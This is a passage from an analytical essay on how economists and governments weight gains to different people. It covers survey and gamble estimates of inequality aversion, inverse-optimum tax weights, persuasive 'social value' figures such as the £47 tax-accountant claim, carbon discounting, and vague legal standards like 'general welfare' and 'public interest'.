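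Many people also found the task hard. α was 0.61 among those who said the questions made complete sense, but −0.10 among the 21% who said they made no sense at all. It was also close to zero among the 16% who found the questions very difficult. People who struggled tended to give every step about the same value, so Layard and Oparina think 0.48 may understate how much the public cares about inequality. That is plausible, but people with less education found the questions less clear, so leaving out the fifth who said they made no sense would make the survey less representative of the public.

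Other features of the survey may have raised α. Before answering, respondents read that people who score 4 or less "are often considered to be in distress or misery". The slider also stopped at 100, so respondents could not value a step further up the scale more than the step from 2 to 3.

It is also unclear what the weights measure. Someone who values the step from 5 to 6 more than the step from 8 to 9 may want to give priority to people who are worse off, or may just think that the lower step is a bigger improvement. An analyst who used these weights and also corrected for uneven steps on the scale could count the same difference twice.

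### Asking through gambles

In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) got a much more egalitarian answer from 300 UK adults. They described the jobs, relationships and fitness of five imaginary people to participants, who typically rated these people's life satisfaction at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Participants then chose between policies, such as one that gave everyone the life rated 6 and another that gave some people the life rated 8 and others the life rated 4. In the scenario, participants would live under the policy themselves, without knowing in advance whether they would win or lose.

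At first, the chance of losing was 1 in 2. If a participant refused, the researchers lowered it to 1 in 5, then 1 in 10, and eventually to 1 in a million. The point at which someone accepts shows how heavily they weigh a loss against an equal gain:

1. Suppose someone is indifferent between the two policies when a share p of people lose. Then U(6) = p × U(4) + (1 − p) × U(8), where U is the value they put on each life.
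2. Rearranging gives [U(6) − U(4)] ÷ [U(8) − U(6)] = (1 − p) ÷ p.
3. So someone who is indifferent when 1 in 5 people lose thinks the two-point loss matters four times as much as the two-point gain.

For policies that didn't risk anyone's death, the median ratio was 4.0. A quarter of participants had ratios below 1.8 and a quarter had ratios above 13.7.

A ratio of 4 gives very little value to gains for contented people. If moving someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, moving them from 4 to 6 is worth 25, from 6 to 8 about 6, and from 8 to 10 less than 2. In Layard and Oparina's survey, the move from 8 to 10 is worth more than 50. Other ways of combining the participants' answers raise the value of that move from less than 2 to only about 7 or 13. The higher figure allows for people's tendency to exaggerate small risks. If the weight falls at a steady rate, it halves with each point of life satisfaction,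 and the buses are worth four times as much as the road.

Refusing a gamble may reflect caution as well as a dislike of inequality. To separate the two, Cooper and colleagues also offered participants medical gambles that affected only themselves. The median ratio was 2.2, and 73% of participants were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives. So caution seems to explain only part of the high ratio. Harsanyi's observer, who ranks societies without knowing which position they will occupy, would treat inequality in society and risk to themselves alike.

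Studies of income show the same pattern. Layard and Oparina report that α is usually between 0.1 and 0.5 when researchers ask whether to take money from a richer person and give part of it to a poorer one. It ranges from 1 to over 3 when they ask people to choose between two imaginary societies, one richer and the other more equal. *Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?* (2005), which used imaginary societies and lotteries, reports a median between 2 and 3. It also found that women and left-wing voters were more averse to inequality, but in Layard and Oparina's survey women were less averse than men, and Cooper and colleagues found no link with politics.

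### Who deserves the money?

All of these questions describe people only by their income or by how well their lives are going. Yet many people would treat two residents on £90,000 differently if one earned it and the other won it in a lottery. In *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory* (2016), Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva proposed giving each person a weight without deriving it from a formula for total welfare. The weight is the value society places on giving that person an extra pound. A tax system is optimal if no small reform that keeps the budget balanced would increase the weighted sum of gains and losses.

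These weights can depend on whether income came from work or luck, or on what someone would have done without the tax. They can also reflect the view that people in the same position should pay the same tax. Saez and Stantcheva (2014) point out that standard formulas can't capture this view. Height predicts earnings, for example, so maximising total welfare might require a higher tax on tall people, which most people would find unfair.

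This flexibility can lead to contradictions. Sher (2024), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, shows that judging small reforms one at a time implicitly ranks whole tax systems, and that these rankings contradict one another if the weights don't have a utilitarian structure. A government could approve each step of a reform and still have no consistent view of whether the final tax system is better than the original.

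*Who Should Get Money?* (Capozza and Srinivasan, 2024) measured weights of this kind with real money. In its experiments, about 4,000 Americans chose between changes to the payments of two real people, knowing only each person's income after taxes and benefits. Each recipient started with $1,500, and some of the changes gave the poorer person more but reduced the total.

On average, participants valued a dollar for one person as much as 66 cents for someone with half the income, so they would take about $1.50 from the richer person to give the poorer one a dollar. About 65% gave poorer people higher weights. Republicans and people with above-average incomes favoured poorer recipients less than other participants did.

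Capozza and Srinivasan suggest income weights with an exponent between 0.3 and 0.6, well below the UK government's 1.3. The transport decision depends on which exponent in this range is used. When the residents' willingness to pay is weighted with an exponent of 0.3, the road comes out ahead by £474 to £378, but with an exponent of 0.6 the buses do, by £487 to £383.

### Working backwards from taxes

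The other approach relies on what governments do. Economists call it the inverse-optimum method, because it reverses the usual problem of finding the best tax system for a given set of weights. It starts from an actual tax system and asks which weights would make it the best one available:

1. Suppose the government gives an extra pound to people with income y, and society values that pound at w(y).
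2. The pound may cost the government more or less than £1, because people change how much they earn and therefore how much tax they pay. Call the full cost g(y).
3. Each pound the government spends at income y then produces w(y) ÷ g(y) of social value.
4. If this ratio were higher at one income than at another, the government could do better by moving money there. So in an optimal tax system the ratio is the same at every income.
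5. The weights w(y) must therefore be proportional to the costs g(y).

*Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights* (Hendren, 2020) estimates these costs from all US income tax returns for 2012, combined with earlier estimates of how people respond to taxes. An extra dollar for the lowest earners costs the government about $1.15, partly because some people adjust their earnings to get a larger tax credit. An extra dollar for the highest earners costs about $0.65, because lower tax rates lead them to earn more and the government taxes the extra income. The US tax system is therefore optimal if a dollar for the lowest earners matters about 1.77 times as much as a dollar for the highest earners.

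With those weights, the road still ranks above the buses. The low-income resident's £200 counts as £230, and the high-income resident's £450 counts as about £293. The middle-income resident also prefers the road, so no positive weight for that resident can reverse the ranking.

Hendren presents the weights mainly as a correction to the compensation test, since in practice winners can compensate losers only through taxes that change behaviour. In the United States, a dollar taken from the top of the income distribution can deliver about 57 cents to the bottom, more than the buses' 40p per pound. If taxes in the region worked the same way, the government could make all three residents better off by building the road and transferring money between them. The council can use the weights this way to estimate what redistribution costs without anyone having to agree that they are fair.

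Hendren also used these weights to adjust economic growth. Average household income in the United States rose by about $18,300 between 1979 and 2012. If the government had used taxes to spread the gains equally, the rise would have been about $15,000.

The weights are much harder to defend as a society's values. Hendren's estimates rise again for the top 1%, which would mean that society values an extra dollar for them more than for people slightly less rich. Hardly anyone believes that, and the rise disappears if the very rich respond more strongly to taxes than Hendren assumed. Estimates for France put the weight of top earners near zero, because tax cuts for them would nearly pay for themselves. This may just mean that French taxes are higher than the best level for any purpose the voters have, not that the French care nothing for rich people.

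The method also assumes that the government has already found the best tax system for its aims. Anyone who uses the weights to judge that same system will therefore conclude that it needs no change. Capozza and Srinivasan add that taxes may reflect lobbying or lag behind changes in opinion. The weights in their experiments favoured poorer people three to six times as strongly as the weights implied by the tax schedule. They estimate that rich people's greater influence on policy could explain roughly half the gap. Lockwood and Weinzierl, in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, applied the method to American taxes from 1979 to 2010 and concluded that drawing moral criteria from policy is harder than economists might hope.

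### Whose opinion counts?

Surveys avoid the problem of lobbying, but a median can hide a lot of disagreement. In Layard and Oparina's survey, α was 0.49 for men and 0.38 for women, so the buses come out narrowly ahead using the men's figure and the road narrowly ahead using the women's. People who rated their own lives 10 out of 10 had an α of only 0.14. Self-interest doesn't explain all such differences, because respondents with household incomes of £60,000 or more were slightly more averse to inequality than those with less than £20,000.

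Public opinion can also be unjust. Manski points out that some people want more of certain kinds of inequality, or want the government to discriminate against certain groups. If researchers asked how much a better life matters for members of an unpopular minority, the median answer might be close to zero. Layard and Oparina's question largely avoids this problem because it describes people only by their life satisfaction. Weights that depend on who deserves help are more vulnerable to this problem. A council that used them would need some principle that a majority could not override, such as equal treatment regardless of religion.

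Elected politicians could also supply the weights. *Distributional weighting and welfare-equity tradeoffs* argues that analysts should correct for the greater value of a pound to a poor person, but leave any extra priority for disadvantaged people to decision-makers whom voters can remove. This makes clear who decides, but the weights may not last. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2025), the first analysis with distributional weights appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, in about 2024, and the government withdrew its guidance on them only a year later.

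### Weights that nobody supplied

Much economic research uses none of these sources. Samuelson expected the value judgements to come from society, but Manski replies that society has never supplied them in usable form, so economists make up their own. Researchers looking for the best income tax, for example, usually assume that everyone has the same tastes for money and free time and cares only about themselves. They also choose for themselves how strongly the formula favours people who are badly off.

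Manski has called some of his own welfare functions "pragmatic" because he based them partly on evidence about people's preferences and partly on mathematical convenience. But he warns that economists sometimes use "a veneer of pragmatism to conflate science with advocacy". They may choose a function because it supports a policy they already favour, and present the result as analysis. Their intent is hard to prove, but it makes little difference to readers, because an exponent chosen for convenience can change the decision between the buses and the road just as easily as one chosen to favour the buses.

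Manski is also suspicious of appeals to "society" as the source of the weights. Saez and Stantcheva say that their weights capture society's concerns for fairness, but Manski objects that this seems to require someone outside society, perhaps a moral philosopher, to assign them.

Manski wants economists to study what people actually prefer, including their preferences about how others fare. He admits that this can't remove the researcher's choices entirely. Economists could ask people which welfare function they prefer, but people would give different answers, and someone would need another rule to combine them.

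This difficulty already arises in the surveys. Layard and Oparina use the median partly because they think the median voter's view should be decisive. Cooper and colleagues calculated what level of life satisfaction, if everyone in the UK had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution, which has an average of 7.45. The answer is 5.69 using the median of participants' views about society, and 6.53 using the mean, which takes account of how strongly each participant feels. The same 300 people would therefore give up about 1.8 points of average life satisfaction for complete equality if their views are combined by the median, but about 0.9 if they are combined by the mean.

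## How estimates of social value carry policy preferences

A phrase like "value to society" can recommend something while seeming only to describe it. Manski warns that economists can pass off advocacy as science. This is hard to check from a formula alone, but easier to check in a finished estimate whose author has published the inputs, because we can change one input and see how much the result changes.

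### Words that recommend

Some definitions change what people approve of while appearing only to explain a word. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson called them persuasive definitions in a 1938 article. He imagined a community that admires "cultured" people, meaning those who have read widely and know the arts. One member cares more about imagination and says that "true" culture is imaginative sensitivity. If the others accept this, they will still admire "cultured" people, but they will apply the word to different people without having been given a reason to admire them.

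The term "value to society" can easily carry a policy preference, because people generally approve of value to society but few have a fixed idea of what it is. Schumpeter made roughly this complaint in 1909. If a campaigner defines a job's value to society by its carbon emissions and then says that the job's value is negative, listeners may come to disapprove of the job without having agreed to the definition.

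The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal argued in *The Political Element in the Development of Economic Theory* (1930) that economists had inherited words such as "utility" and "welfare" from moral philosophy, and that these words still implied recommendations. When an economist says that free trade maximises social welfare, the statement sounds like a measurement, but listeners take it as advice. Myrdal at first hoped to separate the science from the politics, but he later decided that this was impossible and that researchers should state their value judgements openly.

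Ian Little reached much the same view in *A Critique of Welfare Economics* (1950), where he wrote that "the welfare terminology is a value terminology". He thought that economists could replace it with neutral technical words but would then no longer be doing welfare economics.

An estimate of social value can include a policy preference without being wrong, and the policy may be a good one. The problem is that readers may accept the policy without realizing it, because they think they are accepting only a measurement.

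### The tax accountant's £47

In December 2009, a year after the British government rescued several banks, a left-leaning London think tank put a price on six jobs' "value to society". New Economics Foundation's *A Bit Rich* defined social value broadly, as the benefits that people get from goods and services themselves plus any positive externalities. (An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who were not party to the activity that caused it, such as the noise of a road.) Its headline results were:

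| Job | Result |
|---|---|
| Childcare worker | Creates £7 to £9.50 per £1 of pay |
| Hospital cleaner | Creates over £10 per £1 of pay |
| Recycling worker | Creates £12 per £1 of pay |
| City banker | Destroys £7 per £1 of value created |
| Advertising executive | Destroys £11 per £1 of value created |
| Tax accountant | Destroys £47 per £1 of value created |

The two halves of the table use different units. The foundation compared the benefits low-paid workers produce with their wages, but compared the harms high-paid workers cause with the benefits they produce.

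It calculated the most striking figure, for accountants who help rich people and companies avoid tax, in four steps:

1. Tax avoidance costs the government about £25 billion a year.
2. With that money the government could have paid for universal childcare and parental leave, which would have produced benefits worth £50 billion a year.
3. Britain has about 14,000 such accountants, so each destroys about £3.6 million a year.
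4. The only value they create is their own salary, about £75,000. Dividing £3.6 million by £75,000 gives roughly 47.

The second step doubles the result. The £50 billion comes from an earlier study by the foundation and the charity Action for Children, and *A Bit Rich* recommends that the government introduce universal childcare and pay for it by recovering avoided tax. If the earlier study had put the return on childcare at £4 per pound instead of £2, the estimate of the value accountants destroy would have been £95 per pound of salary for the same work. The same imagined scheme raises the childcare workers' figure from about £7 to almost £9.50, because the foundation credits them with half of the scheme's expected net benefit.

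We can redo the sum with other values for the lost £25 billion:

| Treatment of the lost revenue | Value destroyed per £1 of salary |
|---|---|
| Return on universal childcare | £47 |
| Face value, ignoring the clients' gain | £24 |
| Face value, counting the clients' gain with a low income weight | £23 |
| Pure transfer from the government to the clients | £0 |

In the last row, the clients keep what the government loses, so the two amounts cancel. Society still loses whatever the accountants could have produced in other work. If that output is worth as much as their salaries, they destroy £1 of value for every £1 they earn.

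Ignoring the clients' gain treats tax avoidance the way the UK government treats fraud, but avoidance is legal. The third row gives a better reason for a figure of that size. It assumes that the clients have ten times the median income and that the lost revenue would have helped people on the median income. With the government's exponent of 1.3, a pound kept by a client then counts as about 5p. So anyone who thinks that money matters much less to the rich can defend roughly half of the £47 on that ground, but the other half depends on childcare.

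All four rows also assume that the clients would have paid the whole £25 billion without professional help. Some would surely have found another way to avoid part of it.

### The cleaner and the banker

For hospital cleaners, the foundation began with a study of two wards, which suggested that one extra cleaner could prevent five to nine infections a year with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. Each infection costs the health service about £9,000, so the cleaner saves it about £63,000 a year. According to the foundation, this alone is worth £2.30 per £1 of wages. Its own figures imply a ratio of about 5, since a full-time cleaner on the £6.26 an hour it quotes would earn between £12,000 and £13,000 a year.

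To get above £10, the foundation estimated that about 127,000 more people would die without hospital treatment, and credited cleaners with part of the value of keeping them alive because "a hospital could not function without them". This brought the total to £128,344 per cleaner, though the foundation doesn't explain how it chose the cleaners' share.

A hospital could not function without surgeons, nurses or electricians either. If each group took credit for everything that would be lost without it, their claims would add up to several times what the hospital achieves. This is the same mistake as in the example of farmers and their grain, where the value of the whole was confused with the value of the last unit. The ward study avoids it by estimating what one extra cleaner adds. A hospital manager deciding whether to hire another cleaner should use that estimate, and savings of £5 per £1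 of wages are a strong argument for hiring one.

The foundation's method for bankers goes wrong in the opposite direction. It put the cost of the financial crisis to Britain at £2.7 trillion and charged all of it to the roughly 4,000 people in the City of London, Britain's financial centre, who earned more than £1 million in bonuses. This made each responsible for £668 million in losses, or £33.4 million a year over a 20-year career. The foundation credited each with creating £4.71 million a year through output, taxes and jobs, so it estimated that they destroyed £7 for every £1 they created.

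The foundation credited these bankers with 50% of what their part of the industry contributed but blamed them for all of the loss from the crisis. If they also caused 50% of the loss, they destroyed about £3.50 per pound created. If they caused less than about 14% of it, they created more than they destroyed. Regulators, ratings agencies and American mortgage lenders also contributed to the crisis, so the right share is far from obvious. The foundation also counted part of the loss twice, because it added lost output to the rise in government debt, and much of that debt arose because lower output brought in less tax. However, it left out some real harms, such as the effect of unemployment on people and the damage to other countries.

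### The foundation's defence

The foundation was open about much of this. It said that it had "not aimed for precision", that it had chosen jobs to illustrate the problem, and that it wanted to draw attention to the gap between pay and social contribution. It described the estimates as partial and published its inputs in an appendix, so readers can follow the reasoning and redo the sums above.

Its broadest conclusion, that high pay does not guarantee a large contribution to society, also holds after most of the corrections. It still looks true if cleaners create £5 of value per pound of wages and tax accountants create nothing beyond their salaries. An economist who accepts that harmful externalities exist could hardly deny it.

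But people repeat the claim that tax accountants destroy £47 for every pound they create, rather than the broad conclusion. The number is so exact that it looks like a measurement. The foundation could have written that avoided tax would pay for universal childcare, which it believed would be worth twice its cost. Readers would then have seen that accepting the estimate meant agreeing with the foundation about childcare.

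### Tax rates from political opinions

In an early draft of a paper on income tax, Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl (2012), in *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent*, handled the same problem much more openly. They wanted to know how taxes should influence people's choice of profession when some professions help or harm everyone else. Their reasoning starts from a simple rule. If people who earn $1 million impose costs on others worth an average of 40 cents for every dollar they earn, then a 40% tax on the next dollar makes them take those costs into account. If they instead produce 40 cents of benefits for others, the government should pay them a 40% subsidy. (This holds when people respond to tax by changing how much they work. When they respond by changing profession, the average tax rate should match the costs instead, which gives broadly similar results.)

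The goal was to maximize the total, without any preference for helping poor people. The optimal tax therefore depended mostly on the externalities. Lockwood and colleagues could find no convincing data on these, so they made up five sets of estimates. Two were guesses at the views of political movements: the Tea Party, an American movement against taxes and big government, and Occupy Wall Street, a protest movement against banks and inequality. The other three were the researchers' own opinions.

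By November 2015, in a manuscript of the version they published in 2017, Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl (2015) had replaced the opinions with estimates from published research. The table shows the externality per dollar of income in three professions, along with the resulting tax rate on the highest incomes:

| Source of the externalities | Teaching | Finance | Public service | Top tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
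| Tea Party (guess) | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.8 | About −20% |
| Occupy Wall Street (guess) | +2 | −0.8 | +1.5 | Just under 50% |
| Lockwood's view | +4 | −0.5 | +0.4 | About 20% |
| Weyl's view | +4 | −0.7 | +0.7 | Much like Lockwood's |
| Nathanson's view | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 | About 10% or less |
| Published research | +2.28 | −0.33 | Not included | About 35% |

A negative rate is a subsidy, and elsewhere in the draft the researchers mention subsidies for the rich as high as 50%. The first five rates come from the same formula and income data, and differ only because people disagree about what teachers, financiers, officials and other workers do for everyone else. For the last rate, the researchers used a more detailed model of how people choose professions and new estimates of incomes. For all six, value to society means the total of everyone's gains and losses.

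The published research improves on guesswork but still depends on the researchers' judgement. For finance, they counted the entire difference in fees between funds that try to beat the market and funds that follow it as waste. For teaching, they took the 10.5% by which an extra year of school raises earnings and subtracted teachers' pay, which is 3.2% of all income. Where they found no clear evidence, as for doctors and artists, they entered zero, reasoning that people tend to bargain until externalities disappear. In the 2012 draft this was Nathanson's personal position, and three years later it was the default for everyone.

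Some of the remaining choices greatly affect the estimates. Depending on the study used, company managers either have no net effect on others or cost them 7.7% of national income, and the benefits from research are worth between 2.7% and 16.7%. Lockwood and colleagues call their figures highly uncertain and show how the results change under some alternative choices.

Kleven (2025), in *Externalities and the Taxation of Top Earners*, thinks the public argument about taxing the rich is mostly about whether top earners create jobs and ideas that benefit everyone or enrich themselves at everyone else's expense. Kleven draws on a study of what happens to other people's earnings when top entrepreneurs emigrate, which avoids having to estimate each profession's social value. The study implies that when top earnings rise by 1%, everyone else's rise by about 0.11%, so top earners seem to help others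 on balance.

Kleven concludes that the externality lowers the best top tax rate for the United States but still leaves it above the current rate. The best rate is still higher mainly because the formula gives almost no weight to extra income for the very richest people. A reader who rejects that weight could accept the evidence about entrepreneurs and still reject the conclusion.

### The price of a tonne of carbon

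Governments make similar choices in their own estimates, and the sums involved are much larger. The social cost of carbon is the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, in today's money. Officials use it to decide whether a rule that cuts emissions is worth its cost. Most of the harm lies decades or centuries ahead, so the result depends heavily on the discount rate. Economists often build this rate from three parts:

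discount rate = δ + η × g

Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person. As in the income weights, η measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. The term δ (delta) is the rate at which we discount people's welfare only because it comes later.

In a 2006 review for the British government, Nicholas Stern set δ at 0.1%, just enough to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. With η at 1 and growth of 1.3%, the discount rate was 1.4%. The American economist William Nordhaus objected that nobody saves or invests as though they believed in a rate that low. He chose values that fit market returns: δ at 1.5%, η at 2 and growth of about 2%, which give a rate of 5.5%. A loss of $1,000 in a hundred years counts as $249 today at Stern's rate and about $5 at Nordhaus's. Stern therefore recommended large and immediate cuts in emissions, while Nordhaus recommended starting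 slowly.

A second choice is whether to count damage in other countries. American governments have answered both questions in very different ways. These are their figures for a tonne emitted in 2020, in dollars of slightly different years:

| Estimate | Damage counted | Discount rate | Cost per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Trump administration | United States | 7% | About $1 |
| First Trump administration | United States | 3% | About $7 |
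| Biden administration, 2021 | World | 3% | $51 |
| Environmental Protection Agency, 2023 | World | 2.5% | $120 |
| Environmental Protection Agency, 2023 | World | 2% | $190 |
| Environmental Protection Agency, 2023 | World | 1.5% | $340 |

The 2023 estimates also use newer climate science, so the discount rate doesn't explain the whole jump from $51. But the three estimates for that year differ only in the discount rate. At a 3% rate, most of the gap between $7 and $51 comes from counting the rest of the world. A rule that cuts emissions at a cost of $40 a tonne fails under the estimates in the first two rows and passes under the other four.

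It is reasonable for a government to count only the damage emissions do to its own residents, because it answers to them. The UK government's manual likewise counts only effects on UK residents for most purposes. There is also a good case for counting damage abroad, because countries cut emissions partly in response to cuts by others. If each counts only its own damage, all may end up worse off, even by their own narrow standard.

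In May 2025 the White House told agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions except where the law plainly requires it. In a cost-benefit analysis, leaving out that value has the same effect as valuing emissions at zero.

### Cleaner air without a price

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has since done something similar with air pollution that harms people directly. In *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, Feldscher (2026) reported in January that the agency would drop its longstanding practice of calculating the economic value of better health when it sets pollution limits. The decision applied to fine particles and ozone, which cause asthma attacks, heart disease and early deaths. The agency argued that its earlier figures implied more precision than the science could support. It said it would keep estimating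 emissions and considering health, but would not assign a monetary value to health effects until it trusted its models.

When an agency is uncertain how much a benefit is worth, it has good reason to publish a range. Suppose a rule costs industry $100 million and prevents illness worth between $150 million and $600 million. The benefit exceeds the cost throughout that range, so the rule fails a cost-benefit test only if the analysis leaves the benefit out. Forecasts of industry's costs are also uncertain, yet the agency still states them in dollars.

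In 2011 the EPA estimated that a rule on mercury from power plants would cost $9.6 billion a year. It could put a dollar value on only $4 million to $6 million of the benefits from reducing mercury, but the equipment would also remove fine particles, which raised total benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion. Critics of the old practice had a better complaint when they said that the agency was using a mercury law to regulate something else. That is a serious objection about what the law allows, but it doesn't make the benefit estimate wrong, because preventing a heart attack helps people just as much when it isn't the purpose of the rule.

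In February 2026 the EPA withdrew its formal finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles. In September it repealed the limits for power plants. *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026), by the American research institute Resources for the Future, estimates that the health benefits lost through the power plant repeal are worth more than twice the EPA's projected savings, even before counting climate damage. With climate damage included, the combined losses from the vehicle and power plant repeals are more than five times the savings. The institute also expects these repeals, and another that the EPA has proposed, to cause 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050.

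Environmental lawyers have taken the EPA to court over the power plant repeal. In a post titled *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet*, Hankins, Doniger and Levin (2026) accuse the agency of hiding the costs. They work for one of the groups that sued, so they too have a side. Whatever either side's motives, the choice of what to price decides whether the repeal looks like a saving or a loss.

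### What economists value and what they find

These cases could be exceptions. Two studies suggest that values and political views are connected with economists' work more generally.

Victor Fuchs, Alan Krueger and James Poterba surveyed specialists in labour and public economics at 40 leading American universities for *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies* (1998). They asked for opinions on policy proposals, numerical estimates of effects such as how strongly people respond to a tax, and values, including how much efficiency respondents would give up for a more equal distribution of income. Respondents' policy positions were more closely related to their values than to their estimates or political party. Respondents were also more confident in their estimates than was justified, given how widely the estimates varied.

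Two economists who agree about what a minimum wage does to employment may still disagree about whether to raise it. This is harmless if they are open about it, but it means readers can infer less about the evidence from an economist's support for a policy than many assume.

In *Political Language in Economics*, Zubin Jelveh, Bruce Kogut and Suresh Naidu compared economists' estimates with their politics. They identified some economists' politics from campaign donations and petitions, trained a model to predict those politics from phrases in the economists' academic articles, and then applied it to other economists. Even when estimating the same quantity, economists tended to publish estimates that favoured the policies of the side their language leaned towards. One such quantity is how much top earners reduce their taxable income when tax rises. Moving from the most left-wing author's estimate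 to the most right-wing author's lowers the optimal top tax rate from 84% to 58%.

The study doesn't show that politics caused the difference, because an economist who finds that high taxes do a lot of damage has a good reason to vote for lower ones. Economists may also choose methods they honestly think are best without noticing that these tend to give answers they like. Either way, a reader who relies on one author's estimate may be getting a political opinion along with it, and would do better to compare estimates by economists who disagree.

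### Changing one assumption

An estimate can depend on value judgments and still be honest. Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about how much future people should count, but both published their figures for δ and η, so anyone can run one's model with the other's figures. A preference is hidden when it determines the result but looks like part of the measurement.

One way to tell the difference is to keep an author's method, change one assumption and ask whether the author would still accept the answer. Suppose a lobbyist for the tax accountants' clients counts each pound of public spending as worth £1, but assumes that the clients invest the £25 billion they keep in businesses that return £3 for every £1. The clients' £75 billion, minus the £25 billion the government loses, leaves a gain of £50 billion. By the same arithmetic as before, tax accountants now *create* £47 for every pound they earn.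 The foundation would surely reject this and say that the lobbyist had picked a convenient use for the money, but that is also the main objection to the foundation's own figure.

The foundation could also apply its rule to the jobs it admires. Taxes pay for hospital cleaners, and the government could have spent that money on childcare instead. If every pound of public money would otherwise have produced £2 of benefits, a cleaner has to create £2 per pound of wages to break even. The foundation estimates that cleaners create £2.30 per pound by preventing infections, so they would barely break even.

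The same trick works on the two transport projects, since choosing one means giving up the other. With η at 1, three residents, one from each group, together gain a weighted £700 from the buses or £300 from the road. A campaigner for the buses could announce that the road destroys £2.33 of social value for every pound it creates. A campaigner for the road could use unweighted pounds, which give £300 for the buses and £600 for the road, and announce that the buses destroy £2 for every pound they create. Both calculations are correct, but neither campaigner would accept the other's weights, and a newspaper reader who saw only one announcement would not know that the figure depended on weights.

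The same question applies to official estimates. Would the EPA accept it if a future government left out costs to industry because the forecasts were uncertain? If an agency ignores climate damage to foreigners, does it also leave out savings that go to foreign shareholders? Similarly, someone who wants strict climate rules and discounts climate damage at 2% should be willing to use 2% for the airport road, where £1,000 of benefit in year 60 would then count as £305 instead of £147.

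An author can fail the test without meaning to deceive anyone, and may have a good reason to treat two cases differently. The foundation might have argued, for instance, that the government was about to introduce universal childcare and lacked only the money. Once an author gives such a reason, others can dispute it.

Passing the test also doesn't show that an assumption is right. Lockwood and colleagues passed it easily in 2012 by publishing results for views they rejected and putting a calculator online where readers could enter their own. Readers still had to decide whether a banker does more harm than a civil servant, and their answer could change the top tax rate from almost 50% to a subsidy.

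## Why laws and politicians leave the goal vague

A critic of the £47 figure for tax accountants can change the assumed return on childcare and recalculate, but a law that tells officials to serve "the public interest" contains no numbers to change. Lawmakers often write such goals, usually knowing they are vague, and politicians campaign on them. Some of this vagueness has a purpose. Whether it does harm depends mostly on who later decides what the words mean and whether anyone can check that decision.

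### "General Welfare" in the US Constitution

The Constitution lets Congress collect taxes to "provide for the common Defence and general Welfare of the United States". James Madison thought the phrase referred only to the powers listed after it, such as raising armies and setting up post offices, so Congress could spend money only on those. Alexander Hamilton thought Congress could spend on anything that benefited the country as a whole. Scholars still disagree. Georgetown Law's *Related Citations* describes a 2007 article in which Philip Hamburger argued that the phrase only limits the power to tax, because it follows a comma and not a semicolon.

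The Supreme Court sided with Hamilton in 1936 but, in the same case, struck down a programme that paid farmers to grow less. The National Constitution Center calls that result an outlier because the Court has deferred to Congress ever since. In 1937 the Court upheld federal old-age pensions. Justice Benjamin Cardozo wrote, in a passage reproduced in Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *The New Deal*, that the line between general and particular welfare "cannot be known through a formula in advance of the event". He thought Congress should draw the line and judges should step in only if its choice was clearly wrong. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), a dispute about highway money and the drinking age, the Court doubted whether judges could enforce the general-welfare limit at all.

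So Congress decides what the general welfare is, one spending bill at a time. Eastman (2011), in *Enough Is Enough*, complains that the founders meant the phrase to limit spending and that it no longer does. That description is fair, but judges who enforced the limit would need their own definition of welfare, and voters can't remove judges who choose a bad one. Judges also can't easily find a definition in the laws Congress has already passed. Manski points out that those laws would provide one only if Americans had broadly agreed on what the nation should try to achieve, and they never have.

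### "Public interest" as an instruction to officials

Congress used similar language in 1934 when it told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to license radio stations according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". In 1941 the FCC said it would refuse licences to stations whose contracts with national networks gave the networks too much control. The networks sued, arguing that the FCC could deal only with technical matters such as interference, and that if "public interest" covered more than that, it was too vague a standard for Congress to set when delegating its power.

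The networks lost by five votes to two in the Supreme Court's *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943). The majority said that the phrase "public interest" got its meaning from the rest of the law, which told the FCC to encourage "the larger and more effective use of radio". It therefore meant listeners' interest in good use of scarce frequencies. Suppose a town has room for two stations, and one owner gets both licences and broadcasts the same programmes on both. The stations don't interfere with each other, but half of the town's radio capacity is wasted. The majority also thought that a list by Congress of every bad practice would have tied the FCC to the problems of 1934 in an industry that was changing fast.

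This reading narrows the phrase considerably, from everybody's welfare to listeners' use of radio, but it still doesn't give an operational definition. Justice Frank Murphy, who dissented, agreed that the phrase took its meaning from its context, but he saw nothing in that context about network contracts and concluded that the FCC had no power over them. The majority declined to say whether the new rules would serve the public interest, because it considered that a question for Congress and the FCC.

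The FCC was back in court over a different vague goal in the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Phone companies must pay part of their revenue into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The FCC sets the share, which was 25.2% at the start of 2022. The law contains no rate or cap and only requires the FCC to raise an amount "sufficient" for "universal service", which it describes as "an evolving level" of service. Consumers' Research, a non-profit group, said Congress had given away too much of its power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the group thought this especially serious because the payments are taxes.

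The Supreme Court ruled against the group by six votes to three. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but the Court has found only two laws that failed this test, both in 1935. One of them let the president approve codes of "fair competition" for the country's industries with almost no guidance. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that "sufficient" sets a maximum as well as a minimum. A friend who is asked to order sufficient food for five people and orders 500 pizzas has not followed the instructions. The law also requires subsidised services to be essential, affordable and already widely used.

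The phrase "public interest" was a side issue this time. The FCC may add principles of its own to protect the public interest, and the group argued that this let the agency rewrite its own powers. Kagan answered that in a regulatory law the phrase takes its meaning from the purposes of that law, as it had in 1943, and does not mean "the general public welfare".

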